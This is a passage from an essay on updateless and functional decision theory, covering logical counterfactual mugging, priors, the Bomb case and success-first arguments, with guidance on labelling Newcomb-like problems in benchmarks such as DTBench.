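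Abram Demski proposes a simpler approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent thinks for a short, fixed time and then chooses a policy for using whatever she works out later. Her beliefs come from a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argues that any updateless theory faces a difficulty because thinking longer is itself a kind of updating.

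The first stage has to be long enough to give the agent sensible beliefs but short enough that she hasn't yet learned what she should be updateless about. Demski gives no rule for finding this length and calls the method "just a dirty trick". One reader suggested using a still earlier stage to choose it, but then she would need a rule for that stage's length too.

In one of Demski's examples, a creator wants an agent that will plant flowers, and runs her code only if he can foresee that she will plant them. Planting is a nuisance to her, but she would rather plant than never have existed. The case resembles transparent Newcomb, with her existence in place of the full box. She plants the flowers if she chooses her policy before working out that she exists, but if her starting beliefs already include facts about herself, she may conclude that she exists whether or not she plants, and that planting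 gains her nothing.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin is the most familiar problem in which thinking time changes the answer. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin toss with a digit of pi. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on learning that the digit was even.

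The agent ignores the predictor's announcement when she evaluates her options, as an updateless agent should. But she could also calculate the digit herself, and her choice depends on how much of that calculation she takes into account.

| What she has worked out when she values her options | Probability that the digit is odd | Expected value of paying | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
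| A rough method that points to "even" | 5% | $405 | Pay |
| A better method that points to "even" | 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| The digit itself | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

Under policy selection, she pays if the digit was too hard to calculate in the first stage. If the first stage is shorter, she also pays on easier digits, but Demski notes that she then has to take crazier possibilities seriously. In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski asks the same question about a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Many shortcuts give evidence about whether a number is prime, and there is no obvious principle for how many the agent should apply before she decides.

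Vladimir Slepnev considers an extreme version of the puzzle in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Someone who writes an agent's code today without knowing the millionth digit of pi would want the agent to pay. By the time the predictor arrives, the digit may look as obvious to the agent as 2 + 2 = 4. To pay even then, the agent would need a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that she never revises. Slepnev suspects that any agent who can bet on digits of pi needs such a prior to avoid ever regretting how she was built.

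Nesov came to favour refusing in this case. An updateless agent learns from an ordinary observation where she is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but a mathematical discovery can give her information about the whole collection and so change the value of every policy. Nesov's objection is a reason to treat calculation differently from observation, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do when she could learn a fact either way.

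The problem may not be well defined. Dai asked Nesov what would happen if the predictor used the statement "0 is even" instead, and later concluded that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if 0 were odd. There is a fact about what she would do if someone *told* her that a digit was odd, because the predictor could run her program on that input. But a commenter on Slepnev's post observed that if she always checks the digit herself, there is no possible case in which she checks correctly and gets the opposite result.

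Nesov's original answer was that the predictor could find the part of the agent's program that works out whether the digit is odd, reverse its result, and see whether the program still pays. This is easy to imagine for a remote digit of pi, which affects few of the agent's other beliefs. Nesov accepts that it would be far harder for a statement like "1 is even", since so much of the agent's other reasoning depends on 1 being odd.

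Another commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* wrote the problem as a short program. The agent can search only short proofs, the predictor can search medium ones, and proving how the coin landed takes a long one. The agent pays, but only because she can't prove what would happen if she refused. As far as she can tell, a medium proof might show how the coin landed, and then the predictor might reward everyone. An agent too weak to prove how the coin landed is also too weak to prove that this takes a long proof. Demski replied that she could still guess it from experience with similar problems.

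A predictor could avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the question at random. Nesov suggests treating the digit's position as random, and a commenter on Slepnev's post has the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to ask about odd or even. The agent can then understand all the arithmetic and still be updateless about which question she got. *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* points out that her odds depend on how the predictor picks its questions. If it uses the first digit of a very large power, small digits are more common than large ones, and the chance of an odd digit is about 61%.

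### Whose probabilities, and from when

Even with an ordinary coin, two agents who follow the same updateless theory will disagree if their priors are far enough apart. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, paying has positive expected value only if the agent's prior probability of heads is above 1/101. An agent who thinks the coin is fair pays. An agent who thinks it lands heads once in 200 tosses refuses, because she values paying at 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50.

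Updateless theories can disagree even when their agents have made exactly the same observations. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 99.5% of the time reports tails. A predictor then confirms that the coin landed tails and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would hand over the $100 after tails was reported and confirmed.

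| Date of the prior | Calculation | Value of paying | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the witness spoke | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × 0.995 × $100 | $4,950.25 | Pay |
| After the witness spoke | 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 | −$49.50 | Refuse |

Neither agent updates on what the predictor tells her, but they disagree about whether the witness's report is an observation or part of the background. FDT as published doesn't settle this, although the report might count as background by analogy with the termite rumour in XOR blackmail.

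For an artificial agent, the relevant moment could also be when someone wrote its code. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers the rule that an agent should do whatever would have maximised its creator's expected utility at that time. Such an agent pays if its creator was still uncertain about the coin, but refuses if the creator had already seen tails.

The agent could also use the predictor's own probabilities. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed that the agent should reconstruct how the predictor came to choose its question. Demski objected that some muggings are bad deals. Suppose a predictor asks the agent for $10 and would have given her $1,000,000 in a world that her prior gives a one-in-a-million chance. By her prior, the prize is worth about $1, so she refuses. If she used the probabilities of a predictor who gave that world a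 50% chance, the deal would look worth almost $500,000.

Demski prefers the agent's own prior because an agent who uses it has no reason to replace herself with a different kind of agent, since she already follows the policy she would have chosen. Demski became less sure after considering a predictor that simulates the agent with altered beliefs. With such a predictor, the agent and her altered copy might have to bargain. But Demski still held that a predictor who offers long odds for a modest prize is "a cheapskate not worth dealing with".

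Differences between priors matter more when updateless agents meet each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a driver gets 10 if only the other swerves, −10 if only she does, 0 if both do and −100 if neither does. A driver who has to commit in advance should go straight if she thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. Two updateless drivers who both start with that belief will crash. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* attributes this problem to the lack of a shared prior. A single agent can coordinate with her other possible selves because they all start from the same beliefs, but two separate agents may not. Each also has a reason to commit early, before she has learned much about the other.

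### Updating on some things and not others

An updateless agent could ignore her observations when she values her options but still use the results of her calculations. She would then pay in counterfactual mugging if the outcome depended on a physical coin, but refuse if it depended on a digit of pi that she had calculated. Demski finds this division tempting but uncomfortable, and doubts that uncertainty about the world separates cleanly from uncertainty about mathematics. For example, if a safe opens only when someone solves an equation, ignorance about the equation is hard to distinguish from ignorance about the safe's contents.

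*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests using one mechanism for all-upside cases and another, with weaker guarantees, for mixed-upside cases like counterfactual mugging. Proposals for "open-minded" updatelessness instead let an agent revise her prior when she becomes aware of a possibility she had never considered, while she stays updateless about those she had already considered.

Diffractor, the pseudonymous researcher who wrote *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, prefers to restrict the worlds the agent must handle. No method does well in every world where a predictor can respond to an agent's entire policy, because such a world could reward one arbitrary policy and punish all the others. In a narrower class of worlds, an agent might learn from experience which kinds of commitment lead to good outcomes. In 2024, Diffractor had outlined an algorithm but had not finished it.

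These proposals address a drawback of staying updateless. Learning a fact usually helps an agent make better decisions, and refusing to use it helps only when someone has made her payoff depend on what she would have done in other circumstances. An agent can't always tell in advance which facts she would do better not to use, and she may have to learn a good deal before she can make a sensible guess.

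### Which disagreements affect common questions

The choice between actions and policies makes no difference in the usual test problems, because the agent's best response to the observation in question doesn't depend on what she would do after a different one. In transparent Newcomb, this assumes that the predictor forecasts her response to a full box.

The choice of prior is more likely to affect an ordinary test question. If a counterfactual mugging question doesn't say that the coin is fair, or replaces the coin with a digit of pi, two people who both apply an updateless theory correctly may give opposite answers.

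| Source of disagreement | Effect on common test questions | Special problems where it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions or policies | None in the standard versions of transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | The two rooms, the numbered copies, and some asymmetric games against a copy |
| Date or owner of the prior | Can reverse the answer in counterfactual mugging if the question leaves the odds or the agent's starting beliefs unclear | Early hints about the coin, the guard and inmate game, and chicken between updateless agents |
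| Whether calculation counts as observation | None if the coin is physical, but can reverse the answer if it is a mathematical fact | Muggings based on prime numbers or simple arithmetic |
| How long the agent thinks | None if the question ignores computing time | Predictors with limited computing time, and agents who simulate each other |

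## Are there grounds for calling one answer correct?

Neither side can show that its answer is correct without relying on a premise the other side rejects. A test designer can grade an answer against a stated reading of FDT. To grade it as a rational choice, the designer would also have to show whether people should choose updatelessly.

### Four arguments for updateless choice

CDT and EDT agents who knew they were about to face transparent Newcomb would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if you had. This assumes that a good reason for making a commitment is also a good reason for carrying it out. Defenders of updating deny this, because the commitment and the act have different effects. Committing before the prediction makes a full box far more likely, whereas taking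 one box after seeing the million loses $1,000 and gains nothing.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that people would sometimes be better off being irrational. Suppose a woman is thinking of blackmailing a man over an indiscretion. If she knew he would expose her whatever the harm to himself, she would leave him alone. He would gain from being disposed to expose her, but on the standard view it would still be irrational to act on that disposition.

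A second argument starts from the common view among economists that a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb. If the predictor forecasts what she will do with the blindfold on, she expects $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it, so she would pay up to $979,000. A CDT agent would pay nothing, because she takes both boxes whether or not she can see.

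The economists' rule assumes that nobody else's behaviour depends on how the agent will use what she learns. A poker player whose opponents know that she has seen their cards will find nobody to bet against her, although her reasoning is sound. An EDT agent can likewise see the blindfold as a sensible precaution against the predictor, but that doesn't mean she should disregard the million if she sees it.

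Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on average winnings, which are far higher for one-boxers. They suggest it would be strange for a parent to hide decision theory textbooks from a daughter in case she learned the correct theory and did worse. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) replies that the theory a parent would want for her depends on what the parent knows. He argues that if the predictor were long dead and the parent knew what was in the boxes, the parent would hope she followed CDT.

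The averages also include everyone who enters the problem. Schwarz points out that those who take both boxes do better, both among people who see a million and among people who see an empty box. He would judge a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. He admits he can't prove this is the better test.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz objects that the man already exists and would have a much better life if he followed CDT. One reader argued that the story becomes inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned exactly alike, but Schwarz had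 meant the link between father and son to be only probable. The man's choice to have children counts as a success only if we average over possible sons, including those who were never born.

The fourth argument is that a correct theory should recommend its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future predictions of her choices. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that reflective consistency, or having no reason to change how one decides, requires full updatelessness. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would accept an offer today to become someone who pays in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging.

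Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory recommends its own replacement and see nothing irrational in that. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, a CDT agent who rewrote herself would still use CDT in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. She would gain by becoming disposed to pay before the coin toss, but not after seeing tails. So the argument gives her no reason to pay if she first considers the matter when the predictor asks for the $100, a limit that matters for test questions.

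### What the agent can already see

Schwarz's main objection is that updateless advice counts benefits the agent can no longer obtain. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and you will never face anything similar again, so refusing won't deter anyone. If the blackmailer's mistakes are rare enough, FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who has already received the threat.

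Some defenders of FDT reply that the agent can't be sure the threat is real. She may exist only as a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and her decision helps determine whether that is the case. Commenters under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) debated a similar point about transparent Newcomb. One said that a predictor can work out how an agent would respond to a full box even if she never sees one, so the experience of seeing a full box doesn't establish that there is one. Another replied that whatever is happening to him is real by definition.

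This defence changes the problem by supposing that the agent may be a simulation. Seeing the million is then weaker evidence than it seemed, and even a CDT agent might take one box, as Neal argues about nearly perfect predictors. The agent would have a reason to doubt her observation, but she could still update on it. The defence no longer applies if she can tell that she is the real person.

Dominance doesn't show which answer is correct either. Two-boxing gains $1,000 if we hold the contents of the box fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that decision theories differ on what to hold fixed. If we hold fixed the link between the agent's decision procedure and the prediction, two-boxing makes her worse off. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay the $1, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral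 premises.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He uses his Bomb case to argue that FDT violates this principle.

You face two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and nothing in Left if it chose Left. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. According to a note, she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

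CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns. The table assumes that the predictor forecasts your response to seeing the bomb, and that you would take Left if it were empty. *D* is how bad burning to death would be, in dollars.

| Your response to the bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Expected loss beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
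| Take Left | Left is empty and you lose nothing | Left holds a bomb and you lose *D* | *D* × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Left holds a bomb and you pay $100 | Left is empty and you lose nothing | Just under $100 |

If *D* is $10 million, a disposition to take Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. The updateless agent takes Left unless *D* is above about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill gives no figure for *D*, so calling Left the updateless answer requires assuming that the badness of death is finite and below this threshold.

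*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that Left is correct, because people who would take Left almost never find a bomb. It quotes a comparison between criticizing that choice and mocking plane-crash victims for choosing to board a plane that would crash. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, makes a similar comparison with a gambler who took excellent odds and lost.

But the passenger and the gambler chose before they knew the outcome, whereas the agent in Bomb has seen the bomb and can still take Right. The comparisons work only if we treat her as having already chosen, or as bound to choose as if she hadn't looked, and the two sides disagree about whether we should.

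Demski also argues that a problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge their choices by the probabilities in that account. By this standard, someone who would take Left does better. Guaranteed Payoffs instead starts from the situation the agent is in now, and so supports the opposite choice.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by arguing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. This supports one-boxing in ordinary Newcomb but doesn't settle the choice in Bomb. An agent who follows the intervene-then-condition rule accepts the same dependence but takes Right, because she keeps only the cases in which she sees a bomb.

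An agent who updates can still take Left. Under the update-then-intervene rule, she first treats the bomb as evidence about whether the predictor was right. Unless she was almost certain beforehand that she would take Left, she concludes that the predictor correctly expected her to take Right. When she then imagines choosing Left, she imagines the box empty, so she takes Left. Bomb is therefore an objection to any rule that lets her imagine something contrary to what she sees, whether or not the rule is updateless.

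MacAskill's wording also doesn't specify what the simulation saw, as a commenter on his post pointed out. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a real bomb means the predictor made a mistake. Taking Right would not have changed the prediction, so even an updateless agent takes Right. The two readings give different answers only if the simulation saw a bomb.

In that case, the answer may also depend on whom the agent cares about. If she cares only about herself, she may take Right, reasoning that Left would kill her if she is real and that her choice has no consequences for her if she is the simulation. Under updateless decision theory, as the commenter describes it, an agent's preferences are over whole histories of the world and cannot depend on which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish agent would want to commit to Left before opening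 her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but did not see how to show that she must still take Left if she had made no such commitment.

### Objections that do not concern updating

Some criticisms of FDT would apply even if the agent observed nothing before choosing. An FDT agent has to suppose that her decision function gives an output that it mathematically can't give. Schwarz says there are no good models for supposing something impossible. In an ordinary mathematical proof, a contradiction implies everything, so if FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommended two would imply both that box B was full and that it was empty.

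Demski agrees that this is a serious difficulty but thinks other decision theories face it too. An updateless agent can avoid it in the simplest problems. With a complete tree of chances and choices, one can calculate which policy has the highest expected value under the prior, without supposing anything impossible. An answer key for transparent Newcomb can use that calculation if the question specifies how the prediction depends on the policy.

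MacAskill shows why the question has to specify how the predictor makes her predictions. Suppose Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases her predictions on nationality. She may be fairly accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning. On the most natural interpretation, an FDT agent then treats the prediction as merely correlated with its choice and takes both boxes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* agrees and considers this the right answer. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish what FDT recommends, even in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

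One of MacAskill's objections does concern updating, but it rests on a mistake. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He thinks FDT would have her choose avocado because it uses her prior. Demski replies that the best policy by her prior is to choose whichever she finds she prefers. An updateless agent still responds to what she learns, as the commuter does when she sees cloud.

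### Does the chooser receive the gains?

Demski distinguishes all-upside cases, where the chooser receives the gains, from mixed-upside cases, where other possible selves receive them. One could use this distinction to defend one-boxing in transparent Newcomb without also defending payment in counterfactual mugging.

Suppose the predictor reads people correctly 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Of 1,000 one-boxers, 990 find a full box, 980 because the predictor read them correctly and 10 because of the coin. If those 980 had been two-boxers, they would have found the box empty. So nearly everyone who gives up the $1,000 has the million because they are disposed to one-box.

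In counterfactual mugging, only people who see heads receive the $10,000, so those who hand over the money gain nothing from being disposed to pay. Demski's distinction therefore supports one-boxing more strongly than it supports paying.

The support weakens when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose it reads people correctly 2% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes it 51% accurate. An updateless agent still takes one box, because one-boxing yields $510,490 on average and two-boxing yields $491,000. But out of every 1,000 one-boxers, about 510 find a full box, and 490 of those would have found it full anyway. Each of those 490 gives up $1,000 and gains nothing by it.

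Schwarz's objection still applies with an accurate predictor. The agent may have the million because of her disposition to one-box, but it is now in front of her and two-boxing won't remove it. To answer him, she would have to treat the fact that two-boxers rarely reach her position as a reason against two-boxing even after she has reached it. The distinction shows that one-boxers who see the million usually benefit from being one-boxers, but not that they should take one box.

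Someone convinced only by this reason would take one box in transparent Newcomb and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The update-then-intervene rule usually gives the same two answers. Her refusal to pay would be wrong under an updateless answer key, and her one-boxing would be wrong under a CDT key, even though both answers follow from a single principle.

### Why pay after tails?

A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* later asked other forum users why anyone should pay in counterfactual mugging. The commenter accepted that it is worth committing in advance to pay in future muggings, but was unsure what to do if the coin has already landed tails and you have made no commitment.

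Defenders of one-boxing often say that rational agents should win, whatever method of reasoning that requires. The questioner used this principle to argue for refusing to pay, since an agent who has seen tails keeps $100 by refusing. A selfish agent might also not care about a version of herself who saw heads, because that version doesn't exist.

A defender of paying replied that we study decision theory ahead of time to improve our later choices. Now, heads and tails are both possible, and payers do better on average. When the predictor asks for the money, we should use the decision method we now judge best.

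The questioner called this circular because the average includes the heads case, and whether that case should still count is what is in dispute. The defender replied that excluding the heads case because the coin landed tails is also circular, since it assumes that one should update. The questioner admitted having no argument from first principles for considering only the actual case, and had taken it as the natural place to start.

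The defender and the questioner were closer in practice than this suggests. The defender allowed that an agent might reasonably refuse some muggings, such as those whose outcome she already knew when she settled on a way of deciding, as long as she didn't refuse forever. The questioner thought a preference for consistent principles might persuade someone to pay $100, but perhaps not to accept torture. The size of the payment makes no difference in principle if the prize grows with it, but it changes how plausible people find the answer.

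The questioner was eventually persuaded by the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which people who always pay end up $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands. That result doesn't depend on giving weight to a coin result that didn't happen, and it doesn't carry over to counterfactual mugging, where someone who pays on tails loses $100. An EDT agent may pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma even after fully updating, so the result doesn't show that she should stop updating.

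### Judging acts and judging agents

MacAskill suggests that FDT and CDT are answers to different questions. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player also needs advice on how to play, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Likewise, a theory of rational choice may be a standard for judging acts without being a good procedure for making decisions. He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would serve an agent best over her life, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging her acts directly.

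His alternative is "global" CDT, which judges acts, dispositions and rules separately by their effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates. In transparent Newcomb, two-boxing would be the right act, but a disposition to one-box would be the right disposition to have acquired before the prediction. Some people who follow updateless advice accept a similar division. They see updatelessness as a theory of which commitments to make and keep, and grant that keeping a commitment can be irrational when judged as a single act.

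Demski rejects the division. He holds that the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts. He thinks separating the levels clarifies the argument for FDT but doesn't answer it. Under CDT, an agent should still choose a different procedure for later problems, whereas under FDT it should keep using FDT.

Global CDT and updateless theories also differ in practice when an agent first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. Before the coin toss, global CDT favours acquiring a disposition to pay, but acquiring it after tails would do her no good. An updateless agent pays anyway, because she acts on what she would have wanted beforehand, even if she arranged nothing at the time.

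Even if the question is about design, it doesn't automatically favour FDT. Schwarz says that an engineer could give an agent different values instead of a different decision theory. Suppose twins each serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves 10. If each twin cares equally about both sentences, silence is never worse. It leads to 2 years in total instead of 10 if the other is silent, and 10 either way if the other confesses. A CDT agent with such values can stay silent, and one with enough pride can refuse to pay a blackmailer. He says his preferred agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb problems, but that these hardly ever arise in worlds like ours.

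### Testing theories by their results

A more systematic case for judging decision theories by their results comes from Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*. Greene treats each decision problem as an imaginary experiment. The experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and compares how well people do. The answer depends on what the experimenter changes:

| What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Ordinary Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
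|---|---|---|---|
| The act, to measure its effects | Everything the act does not cause, including the prediction | Take both | Take both |
| The act, to measure what usually accompanies it | Only what is evidentially independent of the act | Take one | Take both |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory does not cause | Take one | Take one |

Greene favours changing the decision theory. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but it would be odd if being rational did too. Among people equal in those other respects, the ones who do best should be the most rational.

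A fair comparison of decision theories requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to think, and that their rewards not depend on which theory they follow. Newcomb's predictor meets the last condition because she rewards people for a predicted choice, whatever reasoning leads to it. A demon who kills CDT agents violates it, and Greene compares judging CDT by such a case to judging a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisons only the patients who receive it.

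These conditions answer the simplest version of the complaint, made by both Schwarz and MacAskill, that someone could always punish followers of FDT, but they don't settle every case. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The penalty depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always loses. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this case unfair but have no general method for turning it into an equally hard problem for another theory.

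Greene's approach also doesn't support every updateless answer. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. An FDT agent would still take one box if the forecast depended on the agent's decision procedure.

Similar earlier theories differ over which past moment counts. David Gauthier recommends acting on a plan that was best at some earlier time, but doesn't specify the time. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" follows plans she actually made, so she takes both boxes if nobody warned her about the prediction. Under Christopher Meacham's theory, the agent follows the strategy that was best by her initial beliefs, whether or not she adopted it. Greene points out that if she judges strategies by their causal effects,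 her choice depends on her initial probability that the prediction is still to come. In the ordinary Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor, she takes both boxes if that probability is below about 0.1%.

Greene's argument is a serious reason to favour one-boxing, but it depends on the view that rationality should not be a handicap. Someone who judges acts by their effects can accept that rational people end up poorer when a predictor rewards the opposite choice. She would expect the results of Greene's experiments, because she would change the act and hold the prediction fixed.

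### What a test designer may infer

Both sides agree on many points that a designer can score as right or wrong. A disposition to one-box is worth more before the prediction, two-boxing yields $1,000 more once the box is full, and an agent who could commit herself beforehand should do so. Someone who gets any of these wrong has misunderstood the problem on either reading.

The designer can also grade the final choice against a named reading, provided the question specifies the details that reading needs. "Incorrect" then means that the answer differs from the one the reading gives, not that the choice is irrational.

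If the question asks only what the agent should do, its designer might treat the majority view among experts as correct. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two-boxing as the most common view about transparent Newcomb, so this would favour the answer they reject. But the question would then measure only agreement with those experts, many of whom already hold that one should judge an act by its effects from the moment of choice.

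## How can a newly written problem be labelled?

A designer can label a new problem by writing down how the prediction and the observation come about, then working out and recording the answer under each reading. If the readings disagree, the problem is a *splitting item* and has no single "FDT answer", so the designer has to choose how to score it.

### Questions with and without a correct answer

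DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a set of 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created it to test language models. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes benchmark results, 407 of these are capability questions with objectively correct answers. The other 130 measure a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. These don't count towards the score because they have no such answers.

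The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second expert, Emery Cooper, independently validated all the capability questions. Random guessing would get about 40% of them right, which suggests that most offer only two or three options.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) prints three shortened sample questions and labels each one as a capability or an attitude question. In one of the attitude questions, two exact copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. One copy chooses first, but the other doesn't see the choice. Under CDT the agent should defect, while under EDT and FDT it should cooperate, so the answer depends on which theory one accepts.

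The updateless and updateful readings of FDT agree on this question because neither copy observes anything before choosing. A designer looking for questions on which the readings disagree can therefore set such questions aside. This question still separates CDT from the other theories.

Another sample question is harder to classify. Scientists find a gene that causes heart attacks and also makes people wake up late. Does waking up late cause heart attacks? Kundu and colleagues mark this as an attitude question, although most readers would say that the gene explains both and answer "no". But waking up late could also do some harm of its own without contradicting the story, and "other" is one of the options.

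To apply the labels consistently, a designer needs a test for attitude questions. One possible test is whether two competent people who accept the same facts and apply the same theory could still defend different answers. If they couldn't, the question has a correct answer relative to that theory. For example, the copies' dilemma becomes a capability question if the designer asks what a CDT agent would do.

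### Should Alice wear a sleep mask?

The third sample question is about transparent Newcomb. Alice is about to enter a room where "Newcomb's Demon" will play the game against her, and the question is whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The options are "yes", "no" and "not enough information". Kundu and colleagues label it a capability question.

The shortened question omits how Alice makes decisions. Suppose the mask costs $20, the boxes hold the usual amounts and the demon is right 99% of the time. If she wears the mask, the demon predicts what she will do while wearing it. The table gives her expected winnings without subtracting the price of the mask.

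| How Alice decides | Without the mask | With the mask | Should she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | No |
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | Yes |
| Updateless FDT | $990,010 | $990,000 | No |
| Intervene-then-condition | $11,000 | $990,000 | Yes |
| Update-then-intervene | $990,010 or $11,000, depending on her prior | $990,000 | No if she would one-box on seeing a full box, otherwise yes |

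If Alice follows EDT in the question, the answer is "yes", as it was for the blindfold. Anyone can check this by comparing $11,000 with $990,000, even if they don't think EDT is the right theory. If Alice follows updateless FDT in the question, the answer is "no". She would one-box anyway, and the mask would reduce her average winnings by $10, because she could no longer see when box B was empty and take the $1,000.

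If the question describes Alice as following "FDT", it would also need to specify that this means the published theory. An agent who follows the intervene-then-condition rule sets the same logical node as an updateless agent, but she should buy the mask, because she would take both boxes if she saw the million and the mask keeps her from seeing it.

The answer also depends on how the demon makes its prediction. Suppose it always predicts how Alice would respond to *seeing* two full boxes, even if she wears a mask. An EDT agent would take both boxes if she saw them full, so the demon nearly always leaves box B empty. She then expects $11,000 with or without the mask and shouldn't buy it. If a question specifies EDT but not the demon's method, "not enough information" is a defensible answer.

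### What a designer has to settle

In the sleep mask question, either of two missing details can change the answer. The following steps help a designer find such gaps before anyone takes the test.

1. State what the predictor forecasts. This should be the agent's response to a particular observation, and not simply her act. Give the predictor's accuracy for people who would comply and for people who would refuse, and say how its mistakes come about.
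2. State what causes the observation. Draw an arrow from each event to whatever depends on it, and check whether any chain of arrows leads from the agent's response to what she sees.
3. State what the agent knew before the observation, including whether she knew the rules of the game.
4. State whose probabilities count, and from what time.
5. Work out the answer under each named rule, and under CDT and EDT for comparison.
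6. Record every answer with the values behind it. Write "undefined" where a rule gives no answer, and say why.

The designer first has to stipulate how the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find out what follows from a different output of her decision function. The designer of an invented problem can state what follows. If the designer states only that the predictor is usually right, each reader has to guess how the forecast depends on the procedure.

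The second step shows whether the two updateful rules could disagree. They can disagree only if a chain leads from the agent's response back to her observation. If there is such a chain, the designer has to work out each rule separately.

The third and fourth steps matter most for the updateless answer. Demski and Garrabrant note that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee all the possible situations. Yet in many versions of counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The designer can still label such a problem by stating the probabilities she would have given each outcome if she had thought about it beforehand, since the updateless answer is undefined without them.

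A computer can do the fifth step. The forum post *Implementing Decision Theory* presents a formal language for describing decision problems and a program that works out what CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory recommend. The language can express transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, among others, and the program logs each calculation so that a person can check it. According to the post, parts of the program work poorly or even incorrectly. A designer would also have to add the two updateful versions of FDT. Writing a problem in a formal language is useful even without running the program, because the designer will notice any missing probability.

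An answer can be undefined for two reasons. The question may omit something the rule needs, such as the agent's prior probability of paying, in which case the designer can add a sentence that supplies it. Or the rule may give no answer even when the description is complete, as can happen to the intervene-then-condition rule with a perfect predictor. The designer then has to adopt a convention or leave that rule out of the answer key.

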